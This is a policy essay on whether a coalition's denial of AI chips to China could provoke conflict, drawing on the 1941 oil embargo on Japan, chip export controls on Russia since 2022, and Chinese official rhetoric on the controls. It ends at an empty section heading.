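Japan's leaders had military reasons not to wait, as well as a lack of oil. Their navy had 70 per cent of the tonnage of the American navy in late 1941, and from American building programmes they expected that share to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Concessions seemed unlikely to solve the problem. A paper prepared for the September conference argued that the United States would grow stronger and demand "more and more concessions" afterwards, which is almost exactly the commitment problem Fearon describes. Pride mattered too. Nagano told the conference that surrender would mean spiritual as well as physical ruin, so Japan ought to fight even if it faced ruin either way.

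### Did the embargo cause the war?

Herbert Feis, an early historian of the road to Pearl Harbor, treated the fuel shortage as central. Morton quotes his description of a Japan "crazed by the tick of the clock". Bruce Russett, whom Record quotes, went further and said that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo on strategic materials. Miller (2023) emphasizes money, arguing in *Bankrupting the Enemy* that the United States forced Japan into international bankruptcy to deter its aggression. A country without usable dollars cannot buy oil even if no one has banned the sale, and what happened to the August export licences fits that account.

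The main objection to the comparison is that Japan had chosen expansion long before it lost American oil. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* treats the embargo as one step in an older drive for economic self-sufficiency. Morton describes a 1936 government programme that called for expansion into Southeast Asia to obtain raw materials. Yamamoto conceived the Pearl Harbor plan around January 1941, and the army was training for the tropics by then. Japan decided to enter southern Indochina more than three weeks before the United States froze its assets.

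But these preparations did not commit Japan to war. The army and navy did not agree on a joint strategy for fighting the western powers until mid-August, and the navy did not adopt Yamamoto's plan until October. The embargo explains the timing and urgency of the attack better than Japan's ambitions. It may not fully explain even the timing, since American shipbuilding would have worsened Japan's position every year even if the oil had kept flowing. Japan was also already under severe sanctions, so it moved south partly to escape further sanctions.

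Other scholars ask why American threats failed to deter Japan. Many officials in Washington, including Acheson and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, assumed that no sensible Japanese leader would start a war he was likely to lose. According to Record, the political scientist Scott Sagan rejected the idea that the Japanese were irrational and saw a long debate over "two repugnant alternatives". If defeat in war looked no worse than the peace on offer, the certainty of defeat would not deter anyone. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, had warned in November that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign pressure.

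Record concludes that sanctions can amount to an act of war, that deterrence depends on how the target sees its choices, that fear and honour can move a government as much as interest, and that a war leaders believe is inevitable easily becomes so. He thinks the United States asked too much by demanding that Japan give up China, for which Americans had never been willing to fight, when it could have traded oil for a withdrawal from southern Indochina. This is not entirely consistent with his claim that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. It is also unclear whether a short truce would have lasted, since it would have given the United States three more months to arm, and Japan would have had to trust that the oil would continue after that.

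### From oil to chips

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, applied the comparison to chips in 2020, after the Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei. In *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?*, published in The National Interest, he asked whether a strictly enforced ban might lead Beijing to seek a solution in Taiwan, where TSMC made Huawei's best chips. He thought this unlikely, partly because he expected the ban to be weaker than it sounded, but insisted it was possible. An October 2022 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, took much the same view of the first general controls. A year later, Pringle (2023) reported in *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil* that Dalio, an investor, had said "Chips is like oil back then". Dalio also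 said that neither country wanted a war.

Washington has since gone well beyond the restrictions Allison discussed, and China has not attacked Taiwan. This is only weak evidence against the comparison, because Washington also kept approving large chip sales, so China has never faced a cut-off like Japan's in August 1941.

Roosevelt approved a partial oil embargo, and his officials made it total. This is more worrying for anyone designing chip controls than Allison's account, in which Roosevelt announced an embargo on all oil. Chip denial would rely on a similar system of licences and case-by-case reviews, with companies refusing orders to be safe. In a coalition, several governments would run it at once. Leaders might offer Beijing continued access to some chips and find weeks later that nobody had shipped any. Beijing would probably conclude that withholding those chips was the real policy.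 This raises the risk of escalation, most of all where leaders hope to keep the pressure limited.

The risk of escalation is lower with chips than with oil because a chip can keep working for years, while fuel can be burned only once. Japan's planners could name the months in which their stocks would run out. Chinese planners would see their computing power grow more slowly and fall further behind the best abroad, which is serious but leaves time to negotiate. They could still face a deadline if they expected the coalition denying them chips to reach a decisive AI capability by a particular year, even if all their existing chips kept working.

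Chip denial is also much narrower than the freeze. Japan lost at least half of its foreign trade, along with the fuel for its ships, aircraft and army. China could lose every imported AI chip and still feed its people, run its factories and move its armed forces. The comparison would be closer if each side's retaliation spread to finance, energy or shipping.

China also has better substitutes. Japan tried to ration civilian fuel and make alternatives, but never came close to replacing its oil imports. China already designs AI chips and makes them in its own fabs, though these chips are worse and it cannot yet make enough of them. A government that expects its own industry to catch up has a reason to wait. A strict pause would weaken that reason, because the coalition would have to hold back China's industry too.

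The oilfields of the Dutch East Indies were valuable to Japan because it could hope to capture them and use the oil. Taiwan's fabs are closer to China than the Indies were to Japan, but they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and it is doubtful that anyone could capture them in working order. A Chinese government looking only for chips would therefore have less to gain than Japan did. But Beijing claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, whereas Japan wanted the Indies mainly for their resources. A chip cut-off could therefore add to an existing motive for war without being sufficient by itself.

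In 1941 Japan was already fighting in China, and that war both consumed the oil and caused the embargo. China has no comparable war to supply. The military trend also differs. Japan expected its naval strength to fall from 70 to 30 per cent of America's within three years, while Allison reported in 2020 that the balance around Taiwan had shifted sharply in China's favour. A state that is gaining in ships and missiles has less reason to fight early, even if it is falling behind in AI. Both differences lower the risk for now, but a coalition that imposed chip denial during a Taiwan crisis would lose the benefit of acting while China is at peace.

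Neither side had nuclear weapons in 1941. Today the prospect of nuclear retaliation makes a planned attack like Pearl Harbor far less attractive, which is probably the most important difference lowering the risk. Nuclear deterrence offers less protection against a blockade, sabotage or a limited strike. Japan's leaders thought they were starting a limited war and badly misjudged how the United States would respond, and the same mistake between nuclear powers could be far worse.

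The demands attached to a pause would be easier to accept than the Hull note in one respect, because China would have to stop certain AI projects but would not have to withdraw an army from territory it had conquered. They would be harder to accept in another respect. Hull offered to restore trade if Japan complied, but a state that joined a pause could not expect unrestricted chips for frontier AI, because a pause exists to prevent that use. The coalition would have to offer something else, such as chips for other purposes under inspection. Without such an offer, the excluded state would have even less reason to give in than Japan had.

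## Chip controls on Russia since 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States stopped most sales of advanced technology to Russia, and dozens of other states soon did the same. Unlike Japan when it lost American oil in 1941, Russia had nuclear weapons and another large supplier, China, which stayed out of the controls and kept selling.

### What the sanctioning states imposed

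After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western export controls concentrated on its oil and gas industry, but the 2022 controls targeted its armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) required exporters to get a licence to send Russia anything in seven of the ten categories on the American control list, including electronics, computers, sensors and aircraft parts. The bureau would normally refuse applications, with exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian aid.

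The bureau also wrote two foreign direct product rules for Russia, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. One covered controlled goods going to anyone in Russia. The other covered goods for listed Russian military organisations, including low-grade products but not food or medicine. A Taiwanese fab using American machines therefore needed the US government's permission to supply the Russian army with even a simple chip.

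Countries that adopted similar controls were exempt from both rules, so their companies could deal with their own governments instead of Washington. The first 32 were the members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The United States had 38 partners by December 2023, according to *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler 2023), the congressional testimony of the official in charge of export administration. South Korea and Taiwan also imposed controls, so the coalition included the main producers of advanced chips and memory. A coalition enforcing a pause could recruit members the same way, by applying its rules to every country that did not adopt similar ones.

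The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain then agreed on a list of the goods Russia's arms makers most wanted, so exporters and banks would know which orders to check. The list had 50 entries by February 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority List* (2024) puts integrated circuits in the top tier because Russia's guided weapons need them, Russia lacks domestic production and few countries make them. The lower tiers include other electronics, ball bearings, telescopic sights and machine tools.

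### How supply fell and recovered

American officials claimed early success. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in June 2022 that global chip exports to Russia had fallen by 90 per cent (Euronews, 2022). The US Department of Commerce said that Russia's chip imports had fallen by nearly 70 per cent and that its production of hypersonic missiles had almost stopped. But Ukraine's government estimated that Russia's total missile output rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month at the end of 2023.

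The controls also caused only part of the first fall. Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the Senate that total exports to Russia had dropped by 60 per cent from countries with similar controls and 40 per cent from countries without them. Many companies evidently stopped selling for other reasons, such as payment problems or fear of later sanctions.

In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) used records of individual Russian imports to track goods on the high-priority list, which then had 45 entries, and a wider set of goods useful to the arms industry.

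| Period | High-priority goods ($ million a month) | Wider set ($ million a month) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | 1,040 | 3,210 |
| March to July 2022 | 565 | 1,690 |
| August to December 2022 | 1,040 | 2,410 |
| January to October 2023 | 932 | 2,290 |

Imports of high-priority goods in 2023 were 10 per cent lower than before the controls. This may overstate the drop, because Russia spent an unusually high $1.59 billion a month in the last three months of 2021. Without those months, the earlier monthly average falls to about $890 million, slightly less than Russia spent in 2023. Imports of the wider set of goods recovered less and were still 29 per cent lower than before the controls.

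The goods reached Russia by new routes. Sanctioning states shipped only 4.8 per cent of the high-priority goods that reached Russia in the first ten months of 2023, but companies headquartered in those states accounted for at least 43.9 per cent of them. A chip made in Asia for an American company might be sold to a distributor, then to a trader in Hong Kong, and then to Russia. Sellers in mainland China and Hong Kong made 69 per cent of the final sales, and sellers in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates made smaller shares.

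More recent figures from the Kyiv School of Economics look better for the sanctioning states. In the April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of high-priority goods had been down by more than half for an extended period. In the July edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) put China's share of these imports at 75 to 85 per cent, up from 25 to 30 per cent before the war.

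Much of the gap between a 10 per cent fall and one of more than half may come from a change in data sources. Russian shipment records became incomplete after 2023, so the 2026 editions use sales reported by Russia's trading partners. The United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail, and China and Hong Kong appear to under-report. The true fall in spending is therefore probably smaller than in the 2026 figures. Risinger and colleagues thought quantities had probably fallen even further than spending, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no consistent rise in the prices Russia paid overall, with only the premium it paid to China growing steadily.

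In 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300 per cent for high-priority goods, or about four times the price that China's other customers paid. Russia already paid a premium in 2021 and may buy better versions of some products, so the controls do not account for the whole premium. Compared with world prices, Russia's premium on purchases from all suppliers stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war. The average price Russia paid for Chinese ball bearings roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Russia spent 76 per cent more on them and received 13 per cent fewer, according to research reported in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

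*Western Sanctions Cause Significant Losses for Russia's Economy* (2026), by Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence agency, cites Russian estimates that Russia spent an extra $130 billion on sanctioned Western goods between 2022 and 2025. That figure covers much more than chips, and Latvia has an interest in showing that sanctions hurt Russia.

Pressure on banks quickly closed some of the new routes. In 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of goods in one tier of the list. In July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling such sales. The sales reached $137 million in August but fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat. China's sales had no comparable fall, and their share of the total grew throughout 2023 and then stayed high.

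### Western parts in weapons, and AI chips

*Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in them, according to the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*. American companies had made about two-thirds of the components, according to HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022). One missile contained a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988.

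By January 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented almost 2,800 foreign parts in Russian weapons. Companies in the sanctioning states had made 95 per cent of them and Chinese companies 4 per cent. Russia could have bought many of these parts before the invasion, so their presence alone does not prove that it got around the controls. But Bilousova and colleagues report that Ukrainian specialists who took the weapons apart saw no clear sign that Russia was replacing advanced Western components with its own or Chinese ones. This suggests Russia was still getting new Western components, since it had been using up missiles every week for nearly two years.

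Much less is known about Russia's access to AI chips. American law has barred their sale to Russia since the first controls, and the high-priority list includes their export category. It is hard to tell from trade statistics how many reached Russia, because the customs code for processors covers both cheap controllers and the most powerful chips. Nvidia was not among the 15 largest producers of the high-priority goods that Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023, the smallest of which accounted for $76 million. However, an Nvidia chip inside a server could have counted as a product of the server's maker, and Dell and Supermicro were both among the 15. The tier in which India's sales surged in 2024 also includes computer processing units, so those sales may have included AI servers.

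Russian companies, notably Sberbank and Yandex, have trained their own language models, but none of these models is close to the frontier. A missile needs a small number of chips, some of them decades old, whereas a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of recent ones working together. A smuggling network that keeps a missile factory running could still be far too small to supply a frontier AI project.

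### How Russia responded

Russia responded to the technology controls mainly by buying from other sellers. It paid what Chinese suppliers charged, used traders in third countries, and let importers bring in branded goods without the brand owner's consent. It also learned to build Iranian Shahed drones at home. These responses cost money and made Russia more dependent on China, but they did not threaten the countries that had imposed the controls.

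Russia's limits on noble gas exports came closest to retaliation in kind. Chipmakers use neon in the lasers that print circuits, and Russia supplied up to 30 per cent of the world's neon. Ukraine had been another large supplier until its plants in Mariupol and Odesa stopped work in March 2022. From the end of May until the end of the year, Russia required exporters of neon and similar gases to get government permission. The trade ministry said it aimed to strengthen Russia's market position, according to The Financial Express' *Russia restricts export of key gases for production of chips* (2022). Global Times reported that the Russian state broadcaster RT called the rule a response to the European Union's fifth round of sanctions. That round, adopted in April, covered advanced semiconductors but also coal and much else.

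The measure was mild. It required permits but did not ban sales, and Russia's industry minister later offered to sell foreign partners purified gas from a new plant, according to Interfax's *Russia launches new neon production, ready to export purified inert gases*. In April 2026, Russia imposed a similar permit system on helium, which chipmakers also use (Interfax, *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports*, 2026). This came more than four years after the chip controls, so it is hard to see as a response to them.

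The natural gas cuts did far more damage, but chips had little to do with them. Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, held back some sales to Europe in 2021, before the invasion. After Western governments froze much of Russia's foreign reserves, Vladimir Putin demanded in the spring of 2022 that "unfriendly" countries pay for gas in roubles. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April when they refused. It reduced flows to Germany through the Nord Stream pipeline in June and July and stopped them around the beginning of September. The Kremlin blamed sanctions in general for the stoppage, but Russia most likely meant to weaken European support for Ukraine.

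Russia also lost much of its best market because of the cuts. By the end of 2025 it supplied 12 per cent of the European Union's pipeline gas imports and 13 per cent of its liquefied gas imports, according to *Sanctions monitoring report April 2026* (2026), and the Union planned to end both in 2027. A government considering counter-coercion (pressure on sanctioning states to get sanctions lifted or to deter new ones) might learn from this that buyers who are cut off find other suppliers.

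Russia's nuclear threats had several causes. On 27 February 2022 Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert, citing both the sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO leaders. A week later he compared the sanctions to a declaration of war. This shows that the leader of a nuclear-armed state may describe economic measures as an attack. But those sanctions included a freeze on the central bank's reserves, which was a much more immediate shock than a shortage of chips. His later nuclear warnings mostly concerned Western weapons for Ukraine and the territory Russia claimed to have annexed.

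Russia did not use force against any sanctioning state over the chip controls. Its only response plausibly aimed at the chip industry was the permit system for noble gases, and even that may have had a commercial motive.

### How much the case says about China

This restraint is weak evidence that chip denial is safe. Russia was already fighting a large war when the controls began, so the usual worry that a cut-off might lead to war did not apply in the same way. Its army was busy in Ukraine, and it had little reason to risk nuclear war by attacking a NATO member when it could buy the parts in Hong Kong. The controls also came with financial and energy sanctions, so it is impossible to say how Russia would have reacted to chip controls alone.

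Russia also lacked the strongest motive for preventive war that Fearon and Powell describe. It had little frontier AI to lose, and nobody in Moscow had reason to think, as leaders in Beijing might, that a few years without Nvidia chips would decide the balance of power.

The case does count against relying on the threat of controls to prevent an attack. The United States had publicly warned that it would impose severe sanctions if Russia moved further into Ukraine. Russia invaded anyway, and it apparently used the time before the invasion to stockpile chips. Its monthly imports of top-tier chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million in 2021 to $63 million that December.

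Russia's experience is more informative about leakage, and it suggests that an AI pause would be hard to enforce. The controls raised Russia's costs and probably reduced its chip supply, which made them useful for weakening its army. But even with 38 partners and obvious political support, the United States did not keep Russian weapons production below a fixed ceiling, which a pause would have to do for AI.

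AI chips should be easier to control than the ordinary parts in missiles, since few companies make them and large collections are hard to hide. Even in the Russian figures, the most sensitive chips were harder to replace than bearings, for which Russia found new suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. If China were cut off, it would also have no outside supplier as large as China has been for Russia, so it would have to rely on smuggling, rented compute and its own fabs.

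Controls on China would cost the sanctioning states' companies far more than controls on Russia did. Russia bought a nearly negligible share of these states' exports of high-priority goods, so most of their companies could give up the market without losing much, but China buys a large share. *Emily Weinstein's Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* warned in 2022 that the approach used against Russia would produce "vastly different results" against China, partly because global supply chains are so interconnected. Companies and governments facing larger losses would press harder for exceptions, and each exception would give China another way to get the chips that a pause was supposed to withhold.

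## How Chinese leaders read chip controls

How China would respond to a cut-off depends partly on what its leaders think the cut-off is for. If they see a trade dispute, they can offer concessions to settle it, but if they see a plan to keep China weak, they will expect the pressure to continue whatever they offer, which gives them more reason to resist and make their own chips. Chinese officials have described the American controls both ways since 2022, sometimes in the same statement.

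### From containment to economic coercion

Xi Jinping himself used the harshest language. On 6 March 2023, five months after the first general controls, he told business delegates to China's national advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression" (遏制、围堵、打压; Wen Hui Bao, 2023). Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, noted that Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public.

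In April 2024 he made a similar accusation in a phone call with President Joe Biden. According to the bilingual account published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office (2024), Xi said that China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States was set on containing its high-tech development and depriving it of its "legitimate right to development". But he also said that China's door would be open if Washington wanted cooperation, so he was treating containment as a policy that Washington could still drop. In the same account, Biden replied that the United States did not seek to contain China's development. The Chinese text translates "contain" as 遏制, the verb Xi used in his 2023 speech.

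The ministries usually sound more like parties to a trade dispute. In September 2025, the United States added more Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The Commerce Ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and bullying. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports that the ministry complained of abuse again in June 2026, when the United States moved to close what someone questioning a spokesperson called chip loopholes. The Foreign Ministry had accused Washington of "technological coercion" in April 2026, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026), but it was responding to claims that China had taken American AI laboratories' intellectual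 property.

Both ministries responded to the rule on rented compute on 17 November 2026, the day after its release. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the rule typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for American law applied to companies abroad (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). In the Chinese version of his answer, carried by Yicai, he also accused the United States of suppressing (打压) China's high-tech industries, using the last of the three words Xi had used in 2023.

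The Commerce Ministry was milder. In its Chinese-language statement, carried by National Business Daily, it complained of interference in normal trade, asked Washington to return to consultation, and threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted. The statement does not use the terms "suppression" or "economic coercion".

### What the terms imply

A government that accuses another of overstretching national security accepts, at least in principle, that security can justify some controls, so the two can argue about which goods belong on the list. Both ministries also said in November that the rule went against understandings the two sides had reached. This complaint leaves even more room for bargaining, because it implies a deal Washington could return to.

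Chip controls are hard to bargain over if Chinese leaders see them as coercion. Beijing could in theory give Washington what it wants, but only by appearing to submit to a threat. If Chinese leaders see the controls as containment, they think the aim is a weaker China, and no ordinary concession would satisfy Washington. Calling development a right adds another difficulty, since a government cannot easily trade away part of what it has told its public is a right.

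Using chip denial to enforce a pause would be coercion, because the coalition would be demanding that China stop developing frontier AI. Chinese leaders who already believed that chip controls were meant to contain China would probably see that demand as a new justification for the same aim. Beijing also objects to the kind of coalition that would make this demand. On 16 November, when asked about reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed an agreement on AI supply chains, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said there should be no "exclusive groupings" in AI.

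The two ministries' strongest threat over the November rule was of unspecified countermeasures. Neither called the rule an act of war, whereas Putin came close to calling the 2022 sanctions one. A complete chip cut-off might draw stronger language.

### The American account

American officials describe the controls as narrow. After the 2024 call, the White House said Biden had told Xi that the United States would protect its security "without unduly limiting trade and investment", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The analyst Michael Deng observed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that Washington presented the November 2026 rule as closing loopholes rather than adding restrictions. The rule also exempts some systems that recommend products and posts on shopping and social media sites (NDTV Profit's *China Threatens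 Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*).

Chen Hong, an area-studies scholar at East China Normal University, drew the opposite conclusion from another exemption, which let eligible American companies avoid restrictions that applied to foreign ones. He noted this difference in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. To him, it showed that Washington wanted commercial advantage and technological dominance as well as security.

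American statements give some support to Chinese leaders who describe the chip controls as containment. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its chip rule partly as a way to maintain American leadership, and President Trump then said that he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips. The controls may cover a narrow set of goods, but keeping China behind in a technology central to its economic plans is a broad aim. A Chinese official could reasonably call that containment, although the word also suggests a wish to weaken China in general, which is harder to demonstrate.

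### How far the words show belief

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what leaders think. In his 2023 speech, Xi gave business owners a foreign explanation for a difficult period, although he also mentioned the pandemic and a weak domestic economy. He did not mention chips in the passage on containment. The ministries use nearly the same phrases about every new restriction, so it is hard to tell from their wording how much any one restriction worries Beijing. Officials may also exaggerate their anger to discourage the next measure.

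Chinese officials' statements in closed meetings are somewhat better evidence than their public ones, because they had no public to impress. At talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, they tied progress on safety to the removal of the chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). If this American account is accurate, it suggests that they cared a good deal about the controls. It does not prove that they believed there was a plan to keep China down, since a government with an ordinary trade grievance might have made the same demand.

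Reporters and scholars who follow Beijing mostly think its suspicion of the United States is real. McDonald (2023) wrote in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy* that Chinese leaders believed the United States was out to sabotage their country. After Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg, in remarks carried by NDTV, that summits would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China, and he warned against "excessive illusions".

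Some observers describe a more divided US government. Chen attributed the November rule to domestic political pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington, where the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the Commerce Department to write it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said that officials in Beijing understood these divisions and so had good reason to stay close to Trump. On this view, China can wait for the faction behind a measure to lose influence. Beijing would have less hope of that if several governments had publicly committed to a pause lasting decades.

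### Homegrown chips and the quiet summit

Beijing's conduct suggests it expects the controls to last. Early in 2026 it resisted Trump and Nvidia's efforts to bring the H200 back to the Chinese market. It later let a few technology companies buy the chip in capped quantities, while continuing to promote Chinese alternatives. Beijing may therefore be responsible for some of the gap between the exports Washington approved and the chips that reached China. The delay left Nvidia with unsold stock and a $400 million charge.

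The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, with Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese firms taking the rest. This is real progress, but market share can overstate it, because Chinese firms' share rises when the country blocks or loses imports, even if they make no more chips than before. Global Times (2026) reports that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, expanded its monthly capacity by about 10 per cent in the year to September. That capacity covers chips of every kind, so the figure does not show how many more AI processors the company can make.

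China's drive for self-reliance also began years before 2022, as Pottinger noted, so its spending on fabs is weak evidence of what leaders concluded from the controls. Refusing good chips that are legally for sale is stronger evidence. By capping purchases, Beijing gave up immediate computing power so that its own chipmakers would have customers. Buying as many chips as possible would have made sense if it trusted Washington to keep selling, or if it wanted to stockpile before the next ban.

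Export controls then barely featured in the summit between Xi and Trump in Washington in September 2026. Neither government mentioned them in its first accounts of the meeting, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry left them out of its list of eight results. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, found this "especially strange", because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He thought Beijing had grown more comfortable with the existing restrictions as it became more confident in its own chip industry.

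There are other explanations for the silence. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the American side had excluded security-related export controls from that week's trade talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, thought being seen to make a concession on them would be too damaging at home for either government. Beijing may also have said little to protect a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals.

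Two Chinese ministries condemned the new American rule within a day in November, which is some evidence that Beijing is not confident enough to ignore the controls. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything else, except perhaps Taiwan. Xi himself stayed quiet. In the official account of his Shenzhen meeting with Trump, he asked both sides to address each other's economic concerns and did not mention chips (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). When a reporter asked on 23 November whether Beijing was negotiating to buy less advanced chips, Guo said only that China had already made its position on export controls clear (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*).

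Chan's explanation could still be right, because he was describing comfort with existing controls. Leaders may have grown used to those while treating any new one as a broken bargain. Their confidence may also have depended partly on foreign chips. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling. A coalition that closed both routes would remove well over a third of the expected supply.

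### Who in China gains from the controls

Some Chinese analysts think the controls help domestic industry. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 sales could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said that China's priority was to stop relying on American technology within two or three years, and that the new rule had sped this up. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so the commentators it quotes have reason to sound unworried.

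Investors expected the rule to help some Chinese companies and hurt others. The day after its release, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell 6 to 7 per cent. The controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition with Nvidia but leave Chinese AI developers with less compute. Beijing has often sided with the chipmakers, as it did with its caps on the H200. A strict pause would hurt both groups.

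### Whether they expect superintelligence soon

How much a chip cut-off matters to Chinese leaders depends on what they think AI will become. If they see it as an important industry in which China can tolerate coming second for a while, losing chips means slower growth and lost sales. If they expect superintelligence within a few years, the same loss gives them a much stronger motive for preventive war.

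There is no good public evidence that the top leaders hold the second view. At Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He could have been expressing a fear of superintelligence, or a concern about autonomous weapons or unreliable software. The Bureau of Industry and Security put "American Super Intelligence Technology" in the title of its November announcement, whereas the Chinese Commerce Ministry referred only to remote access to advanced semiconductors. The ministry may have doubted the idea, disliked the American wording or wanted a plainer description.

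The caps on H200 purchases suggest more clearly that Chinese leaders are planning for the long term. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough by 2028 would want every good chip it could get, and would leave support for its domestic suppliers until later. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", but that China might match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available. His view is consistent with the government's purchasing policy, though he does not speak for Xi.

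If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as an industry, that helps explain why four years of controls have produced protests and trade retaliation but no military response. It would be risky to assume they would see a pause the same way. The coalition would have to argue publicly that superintelligence was close and dangerous enough to justify cutting off a market as large as China's. Leaders in Beijing who had doubted this would have a new reason to believe it, just as they lost access to the chips.

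## Whether a pause that also binds its enforcers reads differently

A coalition that told Beijing that superintelligence was too dangerous to build would be more convincing if it had stopped building it. Under a self-binding pause, the coalition halts or caps its own AI developers as well as everyone else's. That would cost American companies revenue and risk a lead that Washington has spent years protecting. A government seeking dominance would not want to do this, so Beijing would have a reason to think that the coalition really feared the technology. Beijing might also worry less about the chip cut-off, because it would no longer expect its rivals to race ahead in the meantime.

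### What makes a signal believable

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the theory behind this argument in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Two states may both want to cooperate but hold back because neither knows whether the other would exploit it. Promises help little, since an untrustworthy state would make the same ones. A costly signal is a step that a trustworthy state would take but an untrustworthy one would not, because it would have to give up too much. The step must be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't take it just to win trust, but small enough that a trustworthy state will still risk it.

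Kydd uses the theory to explain the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many intermediate-range missiles as the United States and let American inspectors verify this. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

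One of Gorbachev's earlier gestures achieved much less. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda, noting that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. A halt in AI training would look more like that moratorium than like the destroyed missiles, unless the coalition made it harder to undo.

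A halt is stronger evidence of sincerity when a coalition seeking dominance would give up more by halting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that the coalition sincerely fears AI and a 70 per cent chance that it wants dominance, and thinks a sincere coalition would halt nine times in ten. If a coalition seeking dominance would halt only two times in ten, a halt should raise Beijing's estimate of sincerity to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 per cent. If such a coalition would give up so little that it would halt six times in ten, the estimate would rise only to about 39 per cent.

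To make its halt hard to fake, the coalition would have to accept the same limits it set for China. A cap set just above what American laboratories had already built would require them to give up little, and so would a cap that exempted military projects. Beijing would also need checks that didn't depend on trusting Washington. Those checks would have to be good enough to find hidden projects, because a state seeking dominance would choose to halt publicly while running a secret programme.

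Checks that could verify such a pause barely exist. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the science of verification as "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out. Shutting down whole data centres would be easier to see, because they would stop drawing power. It would also cost far more, which would make the signal more convincing but any government much harder to persuade.

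### Why the signal might fail

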